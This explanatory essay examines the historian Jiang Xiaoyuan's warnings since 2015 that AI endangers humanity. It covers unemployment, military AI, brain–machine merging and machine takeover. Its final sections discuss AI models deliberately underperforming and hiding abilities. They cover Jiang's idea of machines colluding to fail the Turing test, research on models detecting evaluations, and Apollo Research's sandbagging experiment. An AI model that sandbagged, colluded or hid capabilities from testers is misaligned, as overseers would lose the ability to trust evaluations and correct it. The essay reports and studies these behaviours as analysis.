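# Jiang Xiaoyuan's warnings that AI threatens humanity and should be restrained

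## Who is Jiang Xiaoyuan, and where were the warnings made?

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science who has argued since at least 2015 that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. The firmest record of his warnings comes from Wenhui Daily (文汇报), a Shanghai newspaper. In an April 2015 feature, he told one of its reporters that AI and biological engineering were the two most dangerous things human beings were then doing. *Science & Technology Review*'s *智能机器人会超越人类吗* (科技导报, 2015), "Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?", reprints that feature. In July 2017 Jiang argued his case in a public debate against a computer scientist and a neuroscientist. In Wenhui Daily's record of the debate, *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (文汇报, 2017), he accepts the label of technological pessimist (技术悲观论者), someone who expects the harms of some technologies to outgrow their benefits, and says that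 people should stop some technologies before they develop at all.

At both dates, Jiang headed the institute for the history of science and scientific culture at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He does not build AI systems, and his warnings draw far more on history, philosophy and fiction than on engineering.

### From astronomy to the journal *Nature*

Jiang worked on the history of astronomy long before he spoke about AI. In *耶穌會士與哥白尼學說在華的傳播*, he argued that the Jesuit missionaries who brought European astronomy to China at the end of the Ming dynasty had scientific reasons for teaching Tycho Brahe's system rather than Copernicus's. He said Tycho's system was more accurate than Copernicus's at the time, and also better than traditional Chinese astronomy. He was replying to an influential older account that blamed the missionaries for keeping Copernicus's theory from Chinese scholars and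 so holding back modern science in China. He and Wu Yan also wrote a history of the Purple Mountain Observatory, which Wu Hui (吴慧, 2004) reviewed in *拉着滚动条读历史*.

From 2013, Jiang and Mu Yunqiu (穆蕴秋), a colleague at the institute, published a series of papers on the British journal *Nature*. Jiang told The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news site, that they were studying science fiction as part of the history of science when they noticed the journal's special relationship with the genre. The first two papers showed how much of *Nature* is not scholarship, with its science fiction as the extreme case. The later papers examined the impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Jiang describes it as a game that a private company owns and that can be rigged in many ways.

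He presented this to a general audience in a lecture that Wenhui Daily printed in February 2017, titled *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* ("We can't go on kneeling before the impact factor!"). Jiang said that a decade earlier, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities had paid 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for a single paper in *Nature*. He attributed the journal's standing partly to marketing, saying it had sent Chinese scientists free copies and regular summaries in Chinese since the 1990s.

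Jiang's warnings challenge reverence for science. At the 2017 debate he said that people used to think science and technology were boundlessly good and flawless, but now have to consider the danger as well. Other Chinese scholars in his field share the complaint. In *当代中国的科学传播*, Wu Guosheng (吴国盛, 2016) describes an official tradition of science popularisation under the China Association for Science and Technology and finds some scientism in it, roughly the belief that science is the only sure way to truth and progress. Wu writes that its challengers are mainly historians and philosophers of science. Somewhat surprisingly, then, the same association's journal, *Science & Technology Review*, reprinted Jiang's warnings in 2015 in a special issue for that year's World Robot Conference.

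Jiang's doubts about science extend to whether it can find the truth about the external world. At a panel in 2017, an audience member asked whether scientists and philosophers seek the same truth, and Wenhui Daily (文汇报, 2017) printed the exchange on 19 July. Lin Longnian, the neuroscientist on the panel, answered that philosophy is speculation whose results nobody can check, and that its scope shrinks whenever experiments can address another of its questions. Jiang disagreed and cited the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said Hawking recognised in *The Grand Design* that science may not deliver the truth about the external world, and that people describe that world through a number of pictures, none of them final and all of equal philosophical standing.

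That is a loose reading, because Hawking and his co-author Leonard Mlodinow give equal standing only to models that fit the observations equally well, and they declare early in the book that philosophy is dead. But the exchange explains why Jiang was ready to contradict AI researchers about the future of their field. He thinks that when nobody yet knows the answer to a question, anyone may reason about it, and scientists have no special authority.

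### What the stories are for

Jiang looks for such reasoning partly in science fiction. By April 2015 he and Mu had just finished translating a selection of short stories from *Nature*, about ten of which deal with AI. Liu Liyuan (刘力源), the Wenhui Daily reporter, wrote that most of those ten or so end absurdly and hint at worry. Jiang attributed this to a kind of unwritten rule in the West between science fiction writers and frontier researchers, under which fiction is meant to question the research and depict the bad futures that could follow from it. He added that the *Nature* stories were part of this trend.

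Liu took this as a sign that fear of AI has some basis, but it is weak evidence. If writers follow a rule of imagining bad outcomes, they would write equally gloomy stories about a harmless technology. Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), in *阐释的偏差*, goes further and argues that science fiction films have given the public needless fears as well as needless hopes. Jiang mostly relies less on science fiction as evidence than Liu did. He uses a film or a story to lay out a sequence of events that a researcher busy with a technical problem has no particular reason to think through, and the sequence then has to be plausible on its own.

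Liu wrote the 2015 feature and Jiang is one of several people in it, so it needs some care as a source for Jiang's views. The others include Li Jie (李杰), who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, and Chen Zifu (陈自富), a doctoral student in the history of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong with a background in computing. Both were more doubtful than Jiang that machines would overtake people. Liu's own classification in the article divides worries about AI into three levels: misuse and technical faults, human dependence on computers, and machines that consciously do harm.

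### Strong AI, superintelligence and the Turing test

Jiang's argument depends on a distinction between kinds of machine. Weak or narrow AI does a single job, such as playing Go or recognising faces. Strong AI is a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, and superintelligence is a machine far more intelligent than any human being. (Philosophers also know "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Jiang's use of the term is about ability.)

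In 2015 Jiang described weak, strong and super AI as stages of a single progression. Many people share this view, but Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰, 2025), in the philosophical critique *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, sees breaks in the progression, one of them at the point where a tool becomes an agent. In 2016 Deng Zhidong (邓志东), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, used the distinction between weak and strong AI to reassure people. As Zhu Yehua (祝叶华, 2017) reports in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*, Deng granted that progress since 2012 had been remarkable but saw in it only weak AI for particular uses, with strong AI still a long way off.

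In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people who converse with it can tell it from a person. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do so well at this test that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Chinese experts later disagreed about whether any machine had passed. Deng said in 2016 that one had, but thought this had few implications. Wei Hui (危辉), the computer scientist at the 2017 debate, said that Turing's date had passed and many programs still had difficulty with the test. Jiang had also treated the question as open in 2015. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Dana Mackenzie (2023), in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧*, many users felt that it had both passed the Turing test and made it obsolete.

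### The debate of 8 July 2017

By the summer of 2017, AI was getting heavy coverage in the Chinese news. AlphaGo, Google's Go program, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In January 2017 an online version called Master won sixty games against professional players, and in May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's best player, 3–0 at Wuzhen. In June a system from Chengdu took the mathematics paper of the national university entrance examination and scored 105 out of 150.

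Famous people had been warning about AI for some time. *Scientific American*'s *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* reports that in 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and that the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In late June 2017 the investor Kai-Fu Lee (李开复) warned in The New York Times about AI's effect on the world economy and the balance of power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari spoke in Beijing on 6 July, and two days later a member of the Shanghai audience asked the panel about his forecast that inorganic beings would replace organic ones.

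The Chinese state, by contrast, was promoting AI. It issued its New Generation AI Development Plan that same July, and Liu Haijun (刘海军, 2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, notes that every government work report since then has given AI an important place. None of the speakers on 8 July mentions the plan in the printed record, but it is necessary context for understanding a call to restrain the technology.

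The debate was the 112th of the Wenhui Lectures (文汇讲堂), a series of public events that Wenhui Daily runs, and more than 300 people came. Wei Hui, a professor of computer science at Fudan University, spoke first, on AI twenty years after the chess computer Deep Blue, and stressed how little machines could do. He explained that the Chengdu system had lost marks because many of the questions were in words rather than formulas. He said a computer could not solve an old schoolroom puzzle (a cage holds chickens and rabbits, with ten heads and thirty legs between them; how many of each?), which any current chatbot can solve. The AI that Jiang was warning about in 2017 was very primitive in this respect, as the experts beside him said.

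Wei then joined a panel with Jiang, Lin Longnian (林龙年), who studied the brain at East China Normal University, and Yu Hai (于海), a professor at Fudan's school of social development and public policy. Yu asked most of the questions. He opened by describing AlphaGo as the latest blow to human pride, after Copernicus, Marx and Freud, then led a discussion of the definition of AI, China's place in the field and the prospects for computers modelled on the brain. Jiang does not speak until Yu asks for his judgement on AI and brain science in China, and the argument over whether to restrain AI fills roughly the last third of the page.

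The panel was less evenly divided than the newspaper suggested when it billed the evening as two humanists against two natural scientists. Yu did say that he and Jiang liked free speculation while scientists wanted to solve problems. But he ended by asking people to embrace AI with scientific exploration in one arm and ethical reflection in the other, a much milder position than stopping a technology at the source, which only Jiang supported.

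The people who asked questions afterwards included an engineer, a personnel manager at a power equipment company, an aerospace company employee and a Wenhui Daily reporter. The newspaper's staff edited the event for print over two days, and they seem to have written the headings between the speeches. Some headings are blunter than anything Jiang says beneath them, so they are poor evidence of his views.

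### The dated record

| Date | Text or event | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2015 | Wenhui Daily feature, originally titled "Is AI humanity's 'Terminator'?" | Liu Liyuan, quoting Jiang and others |
| 2015, issue 21 | Reprint in *Science & Technology Review* under a new title | The same |
| 2017 | *今天让科学做什么* ("What Should We Let Science Do Today?"), a book that Jiang called new in July 2017 | Jiang |
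| 8 July 2017 | Wenhui Lecture no. 112, in print on 18 and 19 July | Jiang and the other speakers, as edited by the newspaper |
| 2017, issue 10 | *人工智能：威胁人类文明的科技之火* ("AI: The Technological Fire That Threatens Human Civilisation"), an article in the journal *探索与争鸣* | Jiang |

The book reaches well beyond AI, which Jiang places in one of four types of science and technology.

The table lists only some of what Jiang has written and said about AI. Every entry dates from years before ChatGPT, when the most impressive AI played board games, and Jiang based his arguments on what he thought such machines might become.

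## What harm does Jiang expect even if machines never turn hostile?

Some of the harm Jiang warned of in July 2017 could come from machines no more advanced than those already in Chinese factories. He expected AI to put very large numbers of people out of work, and thought a society in which most people had no job might not hold together. He also compared military AI with the atomic bomb, and suspected that people who joined their brains to computers might lose themselves.

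### Would machines take the new jobs too?

According to Jiang, when the public worries about unemployment, AI experts give the classic answer that a new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. Yet the same experts, he said, also claim that AI will be able to take over more than 90% of jobs. He asked whether the new jobs would fall within that 90%. Nobody on the panel answers him in Wenhui Daily's record of the debate.

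The two claims conflict only if the 90% covers future jobs as well as present ones. Suppose a country has 100 jobs and machines take 90 of them. If the 90% refers only to today's jobs, 90 new jobs for people would make up the loss. If it also covers future jobs, machines would take nine in ten of the new jobs too, and the country would have to create 900 for people to keep 90.

Jiang did not name the experts, and neither Wei Hui nor Lin Longnian gives the 90% figure in the printed record. Estimates of this kind usually start from a list of existing occupations. In the evening's opening lecture, also printed by Wenhui Daily (文汇报, 2017), Wei credited Hawking with forecasting that machines would replace half of 750 human occupations within twenty years. This closely resembles a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who examined 702 existing occupations and put 47%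 of American employment at high risk. Nobody can examine occupations that don't exist yet, so such a percentage can't settle Jiang's question.

Whether new kinds of work would provide jobs for people depends mostly on how general the machines are. Wei described the AI of 2017 as using one method to solve one problem. With machines like that, automating each new kind of work would take its own research project, and people would hold the jobs in the meantime. A machine that learned new work as fast as a person could compete for those jobs as soon as they appeared.

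AI has moved a long way in that direction since 2017. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years, according to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), though he said they still need better physical common sense and lower energy use. His institute wants robots that can cope with any setting, as people do, and such robots would make Jiang's question hard to answer.

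AI researchers have been more cautious, or at least less consistent. Prospect describes a survey of 2,778 of them, released in January 2024, in which their combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. Either they see a big difference between doing every task better and being able to take every job, or their answers depend heavily on the wording.

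The promise of new jobs has also weakened. Li Zheng (李峥), writing on the Chinese news site 环球网 after ChatGPT appeared, said that AI was creating few jobs and that those few required a lot of knowledge. Yin Qi (印奇), chairman of the AI company StepFun, still offered the old reassurance at the World AI Conference in July 2026, saying that the future was not a world of machines replacing people. But according to 凤凰网科技's *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (2026), he also said that AI could now work independently for tens of hours and would give one person the abilities of a whole team. Both statements can be true if demand grows enough to employ everyone who used to be in the team, and Yin's optimism depends on that growth, much as the experts' did in 2017.

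### The workshop in Hangzhou

Si Lu (司露), an audience member and personnel manager at a power equipment company, said that its solar panel plant in Hangzhou now relied heavily on robot arms in posts that monitor the product in real time. The workshop had gone from more than 300 people to 80, and efficiency had risen. The company wanted its workers to master more processes, write programs, read equipment data and adjust the workflow. But Si found them less careful than workers of twenty or thirty years earlier, said they often made errors and missed inspections, and wondered how far the change would go.

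Wei replied that machines easily replace simple, repetitive work, and that China has many labour-intensive industries. He said factories ran short of workers every Spring Festival, when migrants went home, and that factories in Zhejiang, such as those around Wenzhou, badly wanted automation. He called the trend inevitable and its effects "growing pains" that China might have to bear as its industry changed.

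Jiang thought Si's account pointed to both a rise in efficiency and "potential unemployment, or the loss of human value". He wanted people to prepare early.

The workshop shows how quickly a factory can shed most of its posts, but it's weak evidence of unemployment. Si didn't say whether the 220 or more people lost their jobs, moved elsewhere in the company or left voluntarily. Wei's point about shortages matters because a robot puts nobody out of work if it fills a post that nobody will take. But this workshop had evidently been able to find workers, since it once employed over 300 people.

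Earlier in the panel, Jiang said that China led the world in using industrial robots but should remember, while celebrating, that large numbers of workers might lose their jobs. He thought robots were worth considering where they upgrade production technology, but that local governments should not encourage companies to buy them only to cut costs, let alone issue policies that favour it, because the losses might outweigh the gains.

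Jiang's proposal is mild, since companies could still buy whatever robots they liked and would only lose official encouragement. The economic case for it is reasonable, because the company keeps the savings while the local government has to deal with the people out of work. But the two kinds of purchase are hard to tell apart. The Hangzhou plant cut its staff and also changed how the remaining people worked, so an official applying Jiang's test could have decided either way. Cutting costs can also create work if lower prices bring in enough new customers.

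Jiang's advice also leaves out office work, where software was already doing some of the work. Zhu Yehua reported in 2017 that news-writing programs at Tencent and the Southern Metropolis Daily were faster than human reporters and better at keeping to a standard format. In a January 2024 Wenhui Daily feature on generative AI (文汇报, 2024), the economist Avi Goldfarb said that earlier computers had replaced typists and cashiers while making highly educated people more productive, but that AI was now putting pressure on high earners' jobs. He also thought it unrealistic to expect AI to automate all work, because it usually helps with time-consuming chores such as writing emails.

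If he is right about high earners, training workers for more skilled jobs protects them less than it used to. The Hangzhou plant wanted its workers to learn programming, and Li Zheng later listed programming as work that AI could partly take over.

This worry is now common in China. Chen Yun (陈云, 2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理*, lists the shock to employment among the deep problems AI poses for governments. But these are judgements and forecasts, and a count of the jobs AI has removed would be much better evidence for Jiang's prediction.

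### From unemployment to unrest

Jiang asked whether existing social systems and moral codes could sustain a society in which most people didn't work. He acknowledged that these people might live more comfortably or do something creative, but said they might also use their unlimited time to accumulate grievances and so endanger social stability.

On the panel, Jiang said that widespread unemployment was bound to make society irreversibly unstable, but in his reply to Si he called the grievances a potential possibility. The weaker claim is much easier to defend. Pensioners have plenty of free time and rarely threaten the social order, so idleness alone can't be the cause of instability. But they also have an income and a recognised place in society, which people who lose their jobs to machines may not.

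In Liu Haijun's Marxist account, AI raises output and gives people more free time, but private ownership of the means of production turns this gain into unemployment and a "useless class". His remedy is public ownership. The objection has force even for those who reject that remedy, because whether free time breeds grievance depends a lot on who receives the income from the machines. Jiang's question about existing social systems allows for this answer, but he doesn't discuss distribution in the debate.

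He also does not explain why the instability would be irreversible. One could argue that earlier periods of mass unemployment ended because employers came to need people again, and that this would not happen if machines could do the work more cheaply. That argument depends on something close to the strong reading of the 90%, so it has the same weakness as the first step.

In the same sentence as the irreversible instability, Jiang said that AI may eventually even destroy humanity. He gave no reason, and nobody asked for one. Yu Hai responded that existence was the highest principle for human society, Lin put the odds of people destroying the machines or the machines destroying people at 50% each, and the discussion moved on. Jiang has separate arguments for a machine rebellion, but they don't obviously involve unemployment.

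Other writers separate these outcomes. A commentary published by Project Syndicate in January 2025 predicts that AI will cause many years of instability but not human extinction any time soon. Xie (2025) separates them differently, as the title *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* indicates. If Xie is right, AI could be catastrophic without ever taking everyone's job, so the unemployment in Jiang's argument is not a necessary step.

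People who study AI risk often divide it into near-term and long-term threats. Baum (2016) describes one camp that wants action now against superintelligence, even if it is decades or centuries away, and another that finds such fears premature and prefers to focus on existing and near-future AI. He thinks some measures would help with both. In the debate, Jiang connects the two in his sentence about unemployment, where he treats a harm already visible in Hangzhou as the start of a process that ends in extinction. The early part of that process deserves attention whether or not extinction is plausible.

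### Military AI

Jiang spoke only briefly about military AI. He said it was the kind of AI Americans were keenest on, and compared it to the development of the atomic bomb. He drew a conclusion from this about how China should approach its own military AI, but he didn't say what such weapons would do.

Wang Yanyu (王彦雨, 2020), in *人工智能风险研究*, gives more specific examples, including a drone carrying explosives that flew at Venezuela's president during a ceremony in 2018 and an AI pilot that beat a human one 5–0. Wang also describes how an enemy could use AI to tamper with military maps or fake an order to attack, causing a commander to misread the situation and start a war by mistake. All of these harms come from people using the machines or being misled by them.

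Wang cites the Dutch peace organisation PAX, which says that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no hard-to-get raw materials, so manufacturers could produce them cheaply and in huge numbers. In that respect Jiang's comparison understates the problem, because nobody can guard software and small motors the way a few governments can guard uranium.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (贾子方、王栋, 2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They argue that AI makes military units more capable, unmanned units cheaper and battlefield decisions faster. In their view, this strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting the nuclear balance, and so helps preserve a fragile peace between them. They were writing about neural networks that process data by explicit rules. Their argument also concerns great powers, so it offers little reassurance about drones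 used by assassins.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (苏若林、贾开, 2025), two scholars at Jiang's university, have since warned against the nuclear comparison in general. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, they say that it hides differences in what the two technologies are and how they affect the world, and that it encourages people to see AI as a second Cold War between two powers and forget everyone else. Jiang's remark invites both mistakes, though he used the comparison mainly to make a point about attitude.

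### Work and a sense of purpose

People can suffer what Jiang called "the loss of human value" without becoming unemployed, though when he spoke to Si he put the two side by side as if they were nearly the same. Yu, who still had his job, gave an example from his own career. He had spent years working very hard at English and had taught more sociology courses in it than anyone else at Fudan, but now found that the skill mattered less because AI could translate quickly and accurately.

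The article in Prospect presents a thought experiment in which society moves to almost complete automation without hardship or disruption. Would people want to live in that society, or is there some value in human beings doing the work that keeps a society going? Anyone who sees such value has a reason for concern that payments to the unemployed would not remove. Jiang's phrase points to this concern, but in the debate he quickly returns to social stability, which is a different matter because people without a purpose might still be peaceful.

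Zhu Songchun (朱松纯, 2026), a leading AI researcher, describes the same unease in *朱松纯两万字演讲*. He observes that people fear being replaced and pushed to the margins, and have begun to think again about the meaning of their existence.

### Merging with machines

Zhou Meijiang (周美江), an aerospace company employee, said the panel had treated the good and bad sides of AI as opposites, and asked whether people and machines could combine and evolve together. Jiang thought this might be another way for people to disappear. He noted that some advocates of merging expect it to turn humans into gods, but said that once people join with machines, someone or something may be able to manipulate their thinking.

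Jiang gave the example of memory, which people rely on to understand who they are. If a device could implant memories, which he said was one of the first things people discuss about merging, its users might no longer know who they were. Merging might therefore be only a form of being "gently eliminated". The newspaper left out the "might" in its heading, calling merging a mild version of eliminating humanity.

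The argument goes back to John Locke, who held in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person over time. On that view, replacing all of a person's memories would end that person even if the body lived on, but replacing a few would not. People often misremember things, such as a childhood holiday, without ceasing to exist. So Jiang's conclusion follows only for very extensive tampering by devices that can write to the brain. A hearing implant, for example, also joins a person to a machine but doesn't change their memories.

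Implanted memories are more plausible than they may have sounded in 2017. Wang Yanyu cites work by Gisella Vetere, who mapped the brain circuits behind a natural memory and then created an artificial one in another animal by stimulating its brain cells. That is still far from giving a person a false life story. When another questioner raised the more ambitious idea of transferring a whole mind into a machine, Wei and Lin were doubtful. Lin said that building a conscious robot wouldn't necessarily make this possible, and Wei said that nobody yet knew how matter produces consciousness. Their doubts count against the promise of immortality more than against Jiang's fear, since altering a memory doesn't require copying a mind.

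Jiang doesn't say who would do the altering. It could be a government, a company or a criminal, so the harm requires someone's bad intentions or carelessness, but not a hostile machine. In *The real long-term dangers of AI*, Bailey and Schneider share his concern about the mind and argue that people should worry less about the Terminator and more about the freedom to think.

That freedom can also shrink without any implant. In the overseas edition of People's Daily, Wang Meihua (王美华, 2026) worries that students who hand their thinking over to AI will lose the ability to think for themselves. Harari makes a similar point about power in *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (数智奔流, 2026), warning that people will voluntarily give AI the key decisions for reasons of efficiency, competition and convenience.

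Zhu Scott (2019), in *Combining AI's Power With Self-Centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous*, also fears merging humans with machines, but for nearly the opposite reason. She worries about a superintelligence joined to human selfishness, for example through an augmented brain or an uploaded mind, and dismisses robot takeovers as a distraction. Jiang sees the merged person as a victim who no longer knows what is real, while Zhu Scott sees a danger to everyone else. Both outcomes could occur in the same society if a few people controlled the devices and many others wore them.

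In a June 2017 article quoted in Language Log's *The Real Threat of AI*, Kai-Fu Lee mentioned the fear that AI would in effect turn people into cyborgs, but he thought such questions could wait because the situations might not arise for hundreds of years, if ever. Nine years later, Huang Tiejun told 智东西 that data from wearable sensors and brain–machine devices would become the most important material for training robots. To collect this data, brain–machine devices would only need to read from the brain, whereas the harm Jiang described requires them to write to it.

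## Why does Jiang think machines could surpass people and turn on them?

Jiang made most of his case that machines could take over in the April 2015 feature in Wenhui Daily. He argued that nothing rules out machines more intelligent than people, that the final stage of their rise could be very quick, and that rebellious machines might hide their abilities.

### Surpassing the maker

Jiang argued that no theorem proves a created thing can't surpass its creator, and he pointed to children who are cleverer than their parents. He was attacking the view, as Liu describes it, that AI can't overtake humans because people make it and it works by imitating them.

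Chess is a better example, since parents don't design a child's mind. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Garry Kasparov, but their machine did in 1997. So Jiang is right that a machine could surpass its maker, but this doesn't make it likely, just as people are unlikely to live to 200 even though no theorem rules it out.

Jiang accepted in 2015 that AI was still far from surpassing people, but he said that nobody can know when a technical breakthrough will come and that it might come soon. The history of the field supports his point about uncertainty more than his suggestion that a breakthrough might be near. In his 2017 lecture, Wei described decades of failed forecasts. Researchers in the 1960s had expected robot secretaries, robot psychotherapists and a program that could beat a chess master. Only the chess program had arrived, about thirty years late. In the 1980s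 Japan planned a computer that people could talk to in ordinary language, but that plan also failed.

Wei concluded that AI is very hard. But the same record shows that experts are bad at predicting when breakthroughs will come, and that they can also be too pessimistic. ChatGPT came out just over five years after Wei told his audience that a computer would be unable to solve a schoolroom puzzle posed in words.

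### From strong AI to superintelligence

Jiang said the step from weak to strong AI might take decades, but that everyone agreed the step from strong AI to superintelligence would be very fast. He said some people predicted it would take only two years, and nobody predicted more than thirty. If people lost control of AI, they would begin to lose it at the strong stage and lose it completely at the superintelligence stage.

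In fact, not everyone agreed. Jiang gave no source for his figures, but the same two numbers appear in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The median answer gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty, which leaves a 25% chance that it would take longer or never happen.

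The American blogger Tim Urban had cited that survey in an essay that spread widely in Chinese on WeChat from February 2015, two months before Jiang's remarks appeared. Wang Weilian (王威廉, 2015), an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in *奇点理论* that the essay relied on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's theory of the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours. Wang also objected that its hand-drawn charts had no sources or real data behind them.

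Liu gives Hawking's reason for expecting the step to be fast, which is that an AI as intelligent as people could redesign itself ever more quickly, while slow biological evolution holds people back. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so any number of redesigns would fit into two years. But if the remaining problems get harder as fast as the designer improves, every redesign takes a year and there is no intelligence explosion. Jiang doesn't say which of these he expects.

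The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. A self-improving machine would need this ability, because much AI research is software work. But the trend doesn't show that such a machine could keep shortening the time between redesigns.

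### Intelligence without a body

Jiang drew another part of his argument from Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot in human form has a body of limited size, and computer parts can shrink only so far, so its intelligence has a hard limit. Jiang said the internet removes this limit, because a connected machine can draw on thousands of computers elsewhere. He also said the machine wouldn't need arms, citing the television series *Person of Interest* for the idea that it could order a product and have it assembled.

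He was right about how AI would develop. The most capable systems now run in data centres, and people reach them over a network. But the argument sets the limit too low. Wei noted that the human brain runs on about 25 watts, so an object that fits inside a skull can have human-level intelligence. A network could exceed that level if a person or program can turn more computers into more intelligence.

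### Emotion and motive

Jiang also thought that machines might develop emotions once they were complex enough. He saw no unbridgeable gulf between intelligence and emotion, and said that a program that can chat with customers and help them relax must understand something about emotion.

But understanding an emotion is different from having one. Xu points out that a machine can learn to recognise happy faces without ever having been happy. Complexity alone doesn't seem to produce feelings either, since a national power grid is complex but presumably feels nothing. Jiang's view does have philosophical support. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (王晓阳、马迅), in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*, draw on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, so something other than a brain could have it. But on that theory the machine would need the right organisation, which more complexity wouldn't necessarily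 provide.

Jiang doesn't explain why a machine with feelings would be hostile, and his argument would be stronger without this step. Zhu Yehua (2016), in *人机对战再掀人工智能热议*, reports Hawking's view that the danger comes from competence, not malice. A very intelligent AI, even one without emotions, would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would suffer indirectly if those goals didn't match ours.

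### The old chess line

Jiang had a chess program on his computer that kept learning from strong players' games on the internet. (Liu doesn't say which kind of chess, but it was probably the Chinese game.) As the program improved, Jiang rarely won. Then he found a line of play from the Ming dynasty that was missing from the online databases. This line alone raised his win rate from under 20% to 70%.

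The program had learned only what was in its records, and it evidently learned little from losing to Jiang. He said that a programmer could fix this by adding a rule telling it to learn from its opponent after many defeats. He would be frightened if the program went beyond what people had set and produced such a rule by itself. He would take that as proof that AI could learn autonomously, though he admitted that evidence was hard to find.

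This distinguishes learning under a rule from changing the rule, which people often confuse. *奇点降临*, a 2016 article in *Science & Technology Review*, says that the real singularity comes when a program can produce a stronger program, and that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had already come close to this or passed it. But it concedes that the basic learning mechanism had not improved much, so by Jiang's standard AlphaGo was no reason for fear.

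Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. A chess program that learned this way wouldn't have needed a database to find an answer to the Ming line. But people had still written the rule AlphaGo Zero used to learn.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind came much closer to Jiang's case in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). They let many programs learn in a wide range of environments while a second system kept adjusting the learning rule. The resulting rule did better on a standard set of Atari video games than rules people had designed. This is nearly what Jiang said would be frightening, except that the researchers had asked for it, set up the search and measured the result. A machine-made learning rule is therefore less of a turning point than he supposed, though it would be much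 more worrying if nobody had asked for one.

### Failing the Turing test on purpose

Jiang feared that people wouldn't notice at once if machines began to do such things, and that by the time the signs were clear it might be too late. He imagined that if AIs ever rebelled, they would agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test, so that people would stay off their guard. In 2015 he said they would certainly do this, but according to the record of the 2017 debate, he said only that they might. None of the other panellists responded to the idea.

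In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing expected a machine taking the test to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect answers would reveal that it was a machine. Jiang's machines also hide their abilities, but they do so in order to fail the test.

Jiang's suggestion shows why a lack of warning signs offers little reassurance. Failing a test is evidence that a machine lacks an ability only if a machine with the ability would probably have passed. If a capable, hostile machine would fail just as reliably as an incapable one, a failure is no reason to become either less or more suspicious.

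The suggestion is very hard to refute, because even when a machine fails a test, it may be pretending. Zhao Yong and Wang Yao (赵勇、王瑶, 2021) mention in *会说谎的机器人* that after AlphaGo lost one of its five games to Lee Sedol, an expert suggested that it had lost on purpose. A simpler explanation is that Lee played a move the program had rated as extremely unlikely, and the program misjudged the position for several moves afterwards.

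A conspiracy would also be hard to start. The machines would need to find one another, agree, and keep to the agreement without exception. Abilities usually develop gradually, so a machine would probably show some skill at conversation before it could plan how to hide that skill.

Machines have since passed the Turing test openly. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. This caused no general alarm, so the machines Jiang imagined would have had little reason to hide their ability. Passing the test may never have been a good warning sign anyway. Deng Ketao and Zhang Guihong (邓克涛、张贵红) argue in *机器智能何以可能* that Turing never claimed that passing it proved a machine intelligent.

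### Knowing about a test and hiding an ability

Jiang's worry is more relevant to the safety tests that developers now run before releasing a model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

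The suspicion has since become very common. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend). That figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, since a model that always suspected a test would score 100%. But such suspicion does weaken the test. Anthropic says it makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's November 2026 article on the model.

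A model that recognises a test may simply try harder, as a student might in an exam. To hide an ability, as Jiang described, it must also have a reason to score badly and then deliberately do so.

Researchers have produced this on a small scale. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the British organisation Apollo Research gave models multiplication problems and a document saying that high scores would lead developers to remove their arithmetic ability. Several models did worse as a result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got almost every answer right when it had a reason to do well, but only about a third right in this test.

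The researchers had arranged the incentive, and the models weren't conspiring with one another. But the experiment does make Jiang's idea testable. If a model is hiding something, its score should change when the reason for hiding goes away, and Apollo measured whether the score changed.

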